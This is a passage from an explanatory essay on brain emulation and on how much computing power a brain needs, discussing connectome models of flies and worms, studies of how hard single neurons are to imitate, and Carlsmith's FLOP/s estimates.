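The experiment shows that realistic behaviour doesn't require a realistic brain model. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If a trained body walks well with either an accurate brain model or a badly wrong one, its walking is very weak evidence that the model is accurate. Shiu's shuffling test is much better evidence by the same standard, because the real strengths activated MN9 100 times as often as the shuffled ones.

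Eon's fly and the sphinx work differently, however. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon wrote in a post that its team set the link by hand and that the walking program had learned by imitation. If Eon's post is right, its brain model sends commands to a body that can already walk, whereas the worm's neurons were part of the system while the sphinx was learning. In both systems, most of the skill lies outside the connectome. Srinivas Turaga, who works on fly models at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

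The editors at eLife called *The digital sphinx* valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but the three reviewers had reservations. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, but did not test this. In the public reviews, the first reviewer asked for that test and two others, one with a shuffled connectome and one with a simpler system in place of the worm. The same reviewer wanted a fuller description of the methods and noted that copying a short stretch of behaviour may not be difficult.

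The second and third reviewers thought the worm's own rhythms might have helped. A crawling worm bends its body in regular waves, and walking is rhythmic too, so training may have adapted a rhythm already in the worm's circuits to legs. The third reviewer suspected that behaviours without a rhythm, such as navigating by sight, would be harder to produce with a worm's circuits. Brunton and colleagues say signals from the stepping legs drove the neurons' cyclic activity, so some or all of the rhythm may have come from the body instead.

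The main result holds without the missing tests. If a random network made the model walk just as well, the connectome would contribute nothing. If only the worm's network worked, because of its rhythms, the model would still walk like a fly without a fly's brain. The tests matter more for the paper's stronger claim that the exercise teaches "nothing about either animal", which may be wrong if the worm's circuits supplied something useful.

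The third reviewer also asked how the team would have discovered that its model was useless if it hadn't known from the start. The paper contains no answer. A good first step, which Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory described to The Transmitter, is to check whether a randomly connected connectome produces the same behaviour. The September 2026 demonstrations of fly connectomes playing video games need the same check. A high score is evidence about the fly's wiring only if shuffled wiring, with the same amount of training, scores clearly lower.

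### What the worm's wiring leaves open

The 1986 connectome of *C. elegans* has not led to a working simulation, even though an ordinary computer can easily run so small a model. Knowing the wiring has not told researchers how signals move through it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured these signals directly. Researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the paths that the connectome predicts, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses.

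The wiring isn't entirely fixed either. The 1986 map combined pieces of several worms, including a larva and a male. Later work found that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, even though mostly the same neurons touch each other. Many maps also have incomplete data on gap junctions. A modeller therefore has to decide which differences matter, because the map doesn't show this.

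OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its movements. Researchers had measured only a small share of those channels, so the project borrowed values from other species. Its model can crawl, but when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed it, the neurons sent signals to the body without receiving any feedback from the senses.

BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, closes that loop. It has 136 neurons with multiple compartments and 14 types of ion channel, and it steers a body with 96 muscles towards food in a realistic zigzag. The connectome does not give the strengths of the synapses, so its developers used a program to adjust them until the model's activity resembled recordings from worms. The model has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces one kind of behaviour.

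Another approach leaves out the biology and trains artificial neural networks on recordings alone. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, and they could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. The group estimated that predicting roughly two minutes of activity would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The worm may be an unusually hard case because most of its neurons don't spike and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. Shiu's results suggest that wiring reveals more about a fly, at least in short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle. But Shiu and colleagues also conclude, from studies of worms and crustaceans, that connectivity "constrains, but does not dictate" how a circuit works.

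### More maps than measurements

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that brain models are "severely data-constrained". Shiu is one of the review's five co-authors, and it came out six months before his company announced an uploaded fly. Its argument fits what has happened with both animals. Researchers can't emulate a fly because they lack measurements of what each neuron and synapse does. They have enough computing power, since a single graphics processor can simulate an insect's entire nervous system.

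Mapping neurons is getting cheaper much faster than making those measurements. By the review's estimate, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Yet nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing each neuron. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, and most are too slow to show individual spikes. Researchers rarely have both a recording and a connectome from the same animal.

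The review recommends switching neurons on and off, one after another, and measuring the effect on all the others, because more recordings of undisturbed animals would not determine the synaptic strengths either. It proposes starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, where researchers could learn which details matter before anyone pays for a similar effort in mammals.

Eon's fly lacks the nerve cord, which contains circuits that coordinate the legs. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a fly's brain and nerve cord together, so a future model could include those circuits. Eon says it wants to add the nerve cord, and Andregg plans to scan a brain and body together. Such a scan would let the team trace the motor neurons to their muscles and replace much of the link that it set by hand, but the team would still have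 to estimate the strengths of the synapses.

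## How much detail a model of a neuron needs

A modeller who knew the strength of every synapse in a brain would still have to decide how much of each neuron to include. That choice can change the computing power a model needs by many orders of magnitude. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what a human brain would require at several levels of detail:

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
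| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^18 |
| Concentrations of small molecules inside cells (the metabolome) | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The last figure is 10^28 times the first. Markram's estimate for a molecular simulation, 4 × 10^29, falls between the bottom two rows.

Sandberg and Bostrom generally multiplied the number of things a model tracks by the operations needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. Carlsmith noticed that the entry for spiking neurons doesn't fit this method. Multiplying 10^15 entities (roughly the number of synapses) by 10 operations each and 1,000 updates a second gives 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the figure in the table. The way the simulation is programmed changes the estimate even more than this error does. IBM's program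 updated a synapse only when a spike arrived. With that approach, and with each neuron spiking once a second, the same synapses need about 10^16 FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom also polled people at a workshop on brain emulation. Most seemed to expect emulation to require a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in computing power. The poll was informal, and Carlsmith suspects that the people who chose to attend were not typical of the field. They were also considering emulation, which may take more computing power than an AI system needs to do the same tasks as a brain.

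### Training a network to imitate a neuron

One way to measure how complicated a neuron is, without deciding in advance which parts matter, is to see how large an artificial neural network has to be to predict its spikes. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) applied this test to a simulated neuron, a multicompartment model of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel in its branches.

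The team sent random spikes to synapses all over the model's branches. At its peak, the input matched that of 8,000 excitatory synapses each delivering one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each delivering four spikes a second. The artificial network received the same spikes in one-millisecond steps and, for each step, had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the neuron would spike.

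The researchers scored the spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a network with a single hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) reached 0.9971. The layer 5 neuron was much harder to predict, and simpler networks failed before one with seven layers of 128 units reached 0.9911 and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. The abstract of the version published in 2021, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers.

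An AUC of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because the neuron spiked only about once a second and the other 999 milliseconds were easy to get right. When the team turned the network's ratings into definite predictions, they allowed false alarms in 0.2 percent of the milliseconds without a spike. That is about two false alarms a second, or twice the number of real spikes. Many of them may be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, which this method counts as errors.

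The researchers suspected that the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels at excitatory synapses that pass much more current when the voltage around them is already raised. Neighbouring synapses that are active together can therefore produce a much larger response than the sum of their separate effects. The channels also close slowly, over tens of milliseconds, so the inputs don't have to arrive at exactly the same time.

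When the team removed the NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had with the receptors in place, with an AUC of 0.9913. (The neuron now received less current, so the team increased its input to keep it spiking once a second.) The small network also gave almost no weight to synapses on the neuron's most distant branches, which suggests that these inputs need NMDA receptors to affect the output. The single hidden unit that had imitated the integrate-and-fire neuron still could not imitate this one, so the branches and other channels contributed something too.

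The experiment shows that this model neuron does things a point neuron can't. It is weaker evidence about real neurons, because researchers cannot yet stimulate all of a living neuron's synapses in a chosen pattern and record the result. The input was also random, whereas a brain might send its neurons more orderly patterns, and a simpler imitation would be enough for those.

### Human neurons and rat neurons

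In July 2026 the same laboratory and a colleague in Amsterdam published a comparison of human and rat neurons in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, describes models of 12 neurons from each species, three from each of four depths in the cortex, with shapes taken from real cells. The team gave all the models the same passive membrane properties but used measurements to give each species different synapses. They adjusted the input so that every neuron spiked about once a second.

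This time the researchers kept the network the same, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how badly it did. They converted the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. The human neurons averaged 0.3803 and the rat neurons 0.2244, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network's shortfall from a perfect score was therefore about twice as large for human neurons. The scores for individual neurons in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data that Aizenbud and colleagues released with the PNAS paper, give the same averages, and the lowest human score (0.3146) is well above the highest rat score (0.2510). The difference is consistent but small compared with the gaps between the rows of Sandberg and Bostrom's table.

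The total surface area of a neuron's branches explained 74 percent of the variation in the index. Synapses also mattered, since the human-shaped neurons still scored higher than the rat neurons when given rat synapses, but by less. Human synapses in the models had stronger NMDA currents that rose more steeply with voltage, and replacing either property with the rat version removed most of the human synapses' effect. The preprint also reports that 23 features of shape can explain the index completely, but this means little because 23 features and a constant can fit almost any 24 numbers exactly.

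Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on the network used to measure it. In a check on some of the neurons, two-layer and seven-layer networks produced the same ranking. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review from the same group, reports that a human neuron was harder to imitate than a rat neuron at every network depth tried. The ranking therefore looks more reliable than the scores.

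The models' most important omission is active ion channels in the branches, apart from those at the synapses. The team left them out because few models with such channels have been checked against experiments. Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) recorded from human and rat dendrites and found that the human ones were more electrically separate from the rest of the cell, which fits the new result. But the human dendrites also had a lower density of ion channels, so adding those channels to the models could increase the complexity of rat neurons more than that of human ones. It could also increase the complexity of human neurons more, because some channels behave differently in human dendrites.

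The study compared human neurons only with rat neurons, but its publicity made a broader claim. Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, wrote that human neurons perform more complex computations than those of "other mammals", and Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) repeated the comparison. A link to intelligence is also speculative, because the index measures how hard a neuron is to imitate, and a response can be hard to imitate without being useful.

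The newer results also suggest that "seven layers" is not a fixed property of cortical neurons. The three-layer network reached an AUC above 0.99 for all 12 human neurons, about as good as Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network did for a rat neuron. The comparison isn't exact, since the rat neuron model had active channels in its branches. Still, the required depth clearly depends on which channels the modeller includes and how accurate the imitation has to be.

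### The cost of 86 billion imitations

The released files make it possible to estimate the computing power of a brain made of such networks. Each three-layer network takes up 59 megabytes, with four bytes per weight, so it has about 15 million weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition every millisecond:

15 million × 2 × 1,000 = 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron

The total is about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain's 86 billion neurons, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for the 16 billion in the cortex alone. The cortical figure is easier to defend because both studies modelled cortical pyramidal neurons, and most of the brain's other neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. The seven-layer network of 2020 had layers of the same width, so its computing requirement should be of the same order of magnitude.

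This is the amount of computation needed for one way of imitating neurons, and other ways need less. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure of complexity an "upper bound" because their training method may have missed a much smaller network that works just as well. They tried only two types of network.

The same network could run with far less arithmetic. The file labels suggest that the first layer uses the last 54 milliseconds of input and the other two use 12 milliseconds each. If so, the later layers contain only about 0.4 million weights, and almost all the remaining arithmetic multiplies first-layer weights by zero, because most synapses receive no spike in any given millisecond. A program that skipped the zeros would need about 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron at the input rates used in 2020, or roughly 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and would make the same predictions.

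The original neuron model may need even less computation. With the assumptions used earlier for Blue Brain's neurons (300 compartments, 10,000 updates a second and 100 operations per update), a detailed model needs about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the network imitating it uses. Beniaguev and colleagues found their network several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model, but this is probably because of the hardware. Graphics processors are extremely fast at large blocks of regular multiplication, while detailed neuron models usually run on ordinary processors that do far fewer operations per second.

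2.6 × 10^21 is not a safe upper limit for a brain either. The networks imitate neurons whose synapses never change, so they leave out learning, and they also leave out neuromodulators and gap junctions. If the brain needs those, modelling them would take additional computation.

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a similar total, 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, in a 2015 blog post. He objected to the usual method of multiplying synapses by firing rates because it ignores dendritic spikes, local pulses that can amplify signals in neighbouring branches. He argued that these spikes make a single neuron comparable to a small convolutional network, a type often used to recognise images. He called his figure a lower bound because it leaves out the work done by proteins and genes. He concluded that machines were unlikely to overtake humans this century.

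The agreement between the two totals is weak support for either, because both calculations give every neuron its own convolutional network. Dettmers's inputs are also inconsistent. He estimated that an adult brain has about 10 trillion synapses, or 116 per neuron, but elsewhere in the post he gave averages of 5,000 or more. "Lower bound" is also the wrong term for a forecast of AI. Proteins process information inside neurons, so a faithful model may need to include them, but an AI system might do the same tasks without them.

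Dettmers made a stronger argument about brain simulations. He thought they would be useful evidence about AI only if they could perform a task, and he gave the example of a simulated visual system that could classify standard sets of images.

### Starting with simple neurons

None of these calculations shows how much detail the brain's abilities depend on. Carlsmith interviewed more than 30 experts and found that their views depended heavily on what they took as the default. Some start with simple models that have had some success, and add detail only with strong evidence that it is needed. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Markus Meister, who accepts that the brain could in theory rely on complex chemistry inside its cells but does not assume that it does.

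Shiu's fly model supports this approach because its identical point neurons were enough for most of its predictions. Its failures probably came from missing background activity and neuropeptides rather than from the neurons' lack of branches, and background activity would take very little computation to add. But the predictions involved short pathways in an insect, which may not need as much detail as a human cortex.

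Artificial neural networks are stronger evidence for forecasting. Their units are even simpler than integrate-and-fire neurons, since they only add up weighted inputs and apply a fixed function to the sum. Systems built from these units now write complex software, so at least some difficult human tasks don't require detailed neurons. This doesn't show that a copy of a brain would work with these units in place of its neurons, because training gives an artificial network connections that suit its units.

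The main weakness of this default is that a modeller can't tell that a function has failed unless someone knows what the function is. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies small circuits in crabs and lobsters, told Carlsmith that you have to know what a circuit is doing to know which details matter, and that nobody knows this for most of the brain. Better recordings might not be enough to find out. Carlsmith cites a study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip. They could observe and change every part of the chip, but the methods did not reveal how it organised its processing.

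### Starting with the biology

Other experts assume that the brain's biological complexity matters until somebody shows that a simpler model captures everything important. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, told Carlsmith that nobody yet knows how much simplification is possible, and that people should therefore focus on the most conservative estimates of computing power. This caution is sensible for someone deciding whether a computer will be big enough for an emulation, but a forecaster who does the same will predict late dates whether or not the detail matters.

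The best evidence for this default comes from dendrites. *Local processors*, a 2026 review of dendrites and AI, argues that understanding the brain's abilities requires considering the full shape of neurons. Beniaguev's experiment supports this for predicting spikes, because removing one type of receptor greatly reduced the size of the network needed. But a model can include branches without having hundreds of compartments. The review describes two main regions of a pyramidal neuron, one around the cell body and one at the end of a long trunk, which receive different inputs and process them differently. A model with one compartment for each region and another for the cell body would capture part of this, and its voltage updates would take about three times as much computation as a point neuron's.

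Similar reasoning applies to a well-known result about the logical function "exclusive or", which gives a positive answer if one of two inputs is active but not if both are. A single point neuron, which only sums its inputs, cannot compute this function. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* describes an earlier study of human neurons by Albert Gidon and colleagues, who found dendrites that respond less when the input becomes too strong. In a model based on their recordings, this allowed a single neuron to compute the function. But three simple threshold units connected in two layers can also compute it, so by itself the result would justify multiplying an estimate of the brain's computing power by about three.

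There is less evidence that a model has to include the metabolome. Memory seems to depend on molecules inside synapses, but many of the relevant changes take minutes or longer, and a program doesn't need to update a slow quantity thousands of times a second. If a program tracked 100 chemical quantities in each of 10^15 synapses and updated each quantity once a second with 10 operations, it would need 10^18 FLOP/s, ten million times less than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for the metabolome. This estimate holds only if a few slow variables can summarise the fast reactions, which nobody has shown for a whole synapse.

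Both the defenders of biological detail and their opponents have a hard standard to meet. Proving that a detail can be dropped requires a model that works without it, and nobody has a complete working model of even a worm. Larson suggested to Carlsmith that this is one reason to build such a model. Once a detailed simulation of a simple nervous system behaved correctly, researchers could remove its parts one by one and see which ones affected its behavior.

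### Different parameters, same rhythm

Marder's own work comes close to such a test. A small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces a rhythm that moves the stomach, so the circuit's function is known. In 2004 she and her colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of the circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and neuron properties. Many very different combinations produced nearly identical rhythms.

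If very different settings can do the same job, a modeller may not need to match every measured value, only to find one set that works. Missing measurements are then less of an obstacle to building something that functions like a brain. But a model can also produce the right output with the wrong settings, which is a problem for emulation because circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can fail differently under stress. When Marder's group later warmed the crab circuit, the rhythms of different animals broke down in different ways.

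The result is much less informative about computing power. All 20 million versions had the same types of channel and synapse, and a simulation takes about as long to run with one set of values as with another. To reduce the FLOP/s, a modeller has to remove equations, and the experiment didn't test which ones were unnecessary.

Carlsmith distinguishes how neuroscientists should do research from how to bet on what they will find. A researcher can reasonably keep every detail until an experiment shows it is unnecessary. For a bet on task performance, the assumption that a simple model is enough has more support, because systems with very simple units already do difficult tasks, and a few extra units or compartments can often reproduce the known effects of dendrites. The evidence still doesn't rule out a requirement above Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, particularly if learning depends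 on fast chemistry that no one has managed to summarise.

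## Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The organisation funds work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know when such AI might arrive. Carlsmith trained in philosophy and describes his figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that this requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

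### Enough computing, not the least possible

Carlsmith looked for an amount of computing that would be enough, given the right software, to do any task a brain can do. He defined a task by its inputs and outputs, and whether the system would be conscious is a separate question. His examples include reviewing a paper for the journal Nature within a week, and getting a perfect score within six hours on the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for university students.

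Carlsmith's analogy is a person who wants to build a brick bridge and has only an old steel bridge to learn from. If the builder works out that 100,000 bricks would do the job of that much steel, then 100,000 bricks are enough. A better design might use far fewer, but the builder can't learn how many fewer by studying the old bridge.

The analogy also explains why he doesn't look for the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. How many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to depends on the purpose of the comparison. Similarly, someone who asks for the brain's equivalent might mean the least computing power that could do its tasks by any method, the amount needed by a system that also works like a brain, or the amount needed by a system that engineers could find by training.

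An estimate based on the brain can be right about how much computing power is enough for a task and still be far above the minimum. For example, a person uses a great many spikes to multiply two 32-bit numbers mentally, while a computer does it with one FLOP. A forecaster who treats the estimate as a requirement may predict too late a date, because a method that needs less computing power could arrive first. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the brain would also be a rough guide to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

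### The estimate, line by line

Carlsmith gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's parts. He reasons that events inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if they change the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out or summarise the rest of the cell's chemistry.

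| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **Total for synapses (FLOP/s)** | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| FLOP/s to work out when a neuron spikes | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **Total for firing decisions (FLOP/s)** | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| **Total for learning (FLOP/s)** | under 10^13 | 10^17 |

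Carlsmith's spike rate is lower than those in most earlier estimates, many of which assumed around 100 spikes a second. It is also lower than the rates in many recordings, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may almost never fire. Carlsmith bases his rate mainly on the brain's energy supply. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 on assumptions that minimize the energy each spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. If the true rate were 10 spikes per second, Carlsmith's high estimate for synapses would rise tenfold.

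The low figure of one FLOP per spike is for a single addition. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program can add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage without multiplying anything. The numbers don't have to be very precise, because synapses seem to have a limited number of distinguishable strengths. One study put the information in a synapse's strength at 4.7 bits or more, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. His high figure is large enough to cover the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, plus complications such as the random failure of some synapses to release their chemicals.

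Firing decisions can matter to the estimate even though the brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons. In this calculation, a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives, whereas a neuron may need updating at every time step. The low figure of 100 FLOP/s per neuron is for a unit like those in artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds. An Izhikevich neuron takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The high figure is for a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which takes 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider this model more detailed than necessary.

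None of those neurons has branches. To estimate what branches would add, he uses an argument from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. If a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function to the sum, and that function takes 10 FLOP, the neuron uses 1,010 FLOP in total. If the inputs are instead divided among 10 branches, each of which applies its own nonlinear function before passing its result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Since a tree can't have more branching points than inputs, even the most elaborate version needs only about 11 times as many FLOP as the point neuron.

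This works only if the point neuron processes all 1,000 inputs at every time step. In Carlsmith's main calculation, it processes only the spikes that arrive, about one per millisecond if each input fires once a second. Updating a hundred branches per neuron every millisecond would then add 1,100 FLOP to the roughly one FLOP the neuron otherwise needs each millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, the total would be about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his range. With a thousand branches per neuron, it would be about ten times the top of his range.

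Learning is one of the largest uncertainties. A simple rule that changes a synapse according to the activity of both its neurons takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network, because each forward pass needs a backward pass of similar size. Another model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps it learn new things without losing old ones. Carlsmith guesses that this would take 2 to 30 times as much compute as a model with one variable per synapse. All of these fit within 100 FLOP per spike. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also learn by adjusting ion channels, which would take more compute because there are many more channels than synapses.

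Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for the brain's other signals, because most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. A neuron may have to spike about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Gap junctions are harder to dismiss. If a program has to update them every millisecond, they would take as much computing as ordinary synapses unless they are about 1,000 times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out mostly because of his impression that neuroscientists consider them less important.

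Adding the three totals in the table gives 3 × 10^17 at the high end, but Carlsmith ignores the factor of three because he considers the ranges too "made-up and arbitrary". He started with one FLOP per spike and then checked how much an extra factor of 10 or 100 would cover, so the matching totals don't show that three separate calculations agree.

### Spikes or time steps

The low and high estimates for synapses differ by a factor of 10,000. The synapse count and the spike rate contribute a factor of 10 each, and better measurements could narrow both. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the amount of computation per spike, which depends on how much biological detail matters.

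The table leaves out an even larger disagreement, over how often to update synapses. Carlsmith counts an update only when a spike arrives, and acknowledges that this choice is "doing a lot of work". Many modellers, including Sandberg and Bostrom, update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, and up to 10^20 at 100 FLOPs per update.

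A program can skip the quiet periods between spikes at a synapse if the synapse's effect on the neuron fades at a fixed rate. When the next spike arrives, the program can calculate in one step how much the effect has faded. This is harder if the effect depends on the voltage of the surrounding branch, as it does at the NMDA receptors that made the model neuron of Beniaguev and colleagues so hard to imitate. The voltage changes whenever a neighbouring synapse is active, so the program has to keep track of it.

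Some arguments for amounts below the range are just as plausible. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the research, Carlsmith (2020) lists redundancy among neurons as a reason that even 10^13 might be more than enough. One study suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about 10 dimensions. If only those dimensions matter, a program could track them and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith finds the arguments for smaller amounts more convincing than those for larger ones, though he adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is strictly necessary.

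### What simulations cost

Carlsmith's survey of earlier estimates includes several based on brain simulations, among them IBM's extrapolation to 10^18 FLOP/s. But he bases his own range on the computation needed to simulate single spikes and neurons. This is the better approach, because the computation used by a whole simulation depends on the modellers' choices and the capacity of their computer as well as on the brain's requirements.

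For example, Izhikevich estimated that running his 2005 simulation in real time would take a million processors at 384 gigahertz, or about 4 × 10^17 processor cycles a second. But he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the model's wiring at every time step. An unknown share of those cycles therefore went into rebuilding connections, which a brain never has to do.

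The time step is also the modeller's choice. One study found that, with standard methods of solving the equations, large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only if the steps are very short, sometimes 0.001 milliseconds. Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo, typically uses steps of one millisecond for networks of equally simple neurons, which recognise handwritten digits and continue sequences of numbers. The shorter steps require about 1,000 times as many updates. Eliasmith's choice is more informative for estimating how much computing power a task requires, because his networks perform tasks.

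Carlsmith tests the method on a machine whose capacity is known. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick:

2 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The V100 can do about 10^14 FLOP per second, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Each FLOP takes the combined work of many transistors, and a model of the transistors has to reproduce all of that work. An estimate based on modelling the brain's neurons and synapses may be too high for the same reason. But an estimate can also be too low if the modeller doesn't understand the device and leaves out something essential.

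### Scaling up from vision

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing power needed for that job to estimate the whole brain's. This avoids having to decide how much of the brain's detail a model must include.

Moravec used the retina. It sends its results to the brain through about a million cells, and he treated each as detecting edges or motion 10 times a second. In his experience with robots, each detection took about 100 calculations:

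10^6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The retina does more than this, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and signaling when an expected flash fails to appear. Two newer artificial neural networks predict the spikes of the retina's output cells. Carlsmith estimates that they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

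Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and nobody knows which ratio to use. Moravec's figure gives between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, and the newer networks give between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers the higher results weak evidence that his main range is too low. The networks are probably inefficient. One of them uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels, twice as much as a program that sorts much larger colour pictures into 1,000 categories at 10 pictures a second.

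Carlsmith also used that picture-sorting program, EfficientNet-B2, to make an estimate from the visual cortex. The program needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about 10 pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he assumed that a fully human-level program would need 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

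The weak point is the estimate that image classification takes up 1 percent of the brain. Carlsmith compares making such an estimate to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. Even the first visual area of a mouse's cortex responds to the animal's movements as well as to what it sees, so no patch of tissue only classifies images.

Progress in AI has since made that guess unnecessary for some tasks. AI systems now solve complex software problems, one of the kinds of task Carlsmith used to define his question. Suppose such a system has a trillion weights and uses all of them, with one multiplication and one addition each, for every word it writes. At 50 words a second it needs 10^14 FLOP/s, which is within his range. This shows only how much computing power is enough for the tasks that AI does as well as people. A system that works on many drafts at once would need more.

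### The energy limit

Carlsmith's third method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases a bit of information. The minimum is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

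An ordinary FLOP erases bits, because it turns two numbers into one and the originals can't be recovered from the result. If each FLOP erased eight bits, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do about 10^21 FLOP/s. With the multiplication circuits in today's chips, which erase many more bits in intermediate steps, the limit would be about 10^19 FLOP/s.

Matching a brain could still take more than 10^21 FLOP/s, because the limit applies to erasing bits, and a process can be hard to compute without erasing any. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number loses no information, since the number and its factors determine each other, but a computer may need an enormous number of FLOP to do it. In principle, a computer designed to run its steps in reverse could carry out very long calculations while erasing very few bits.

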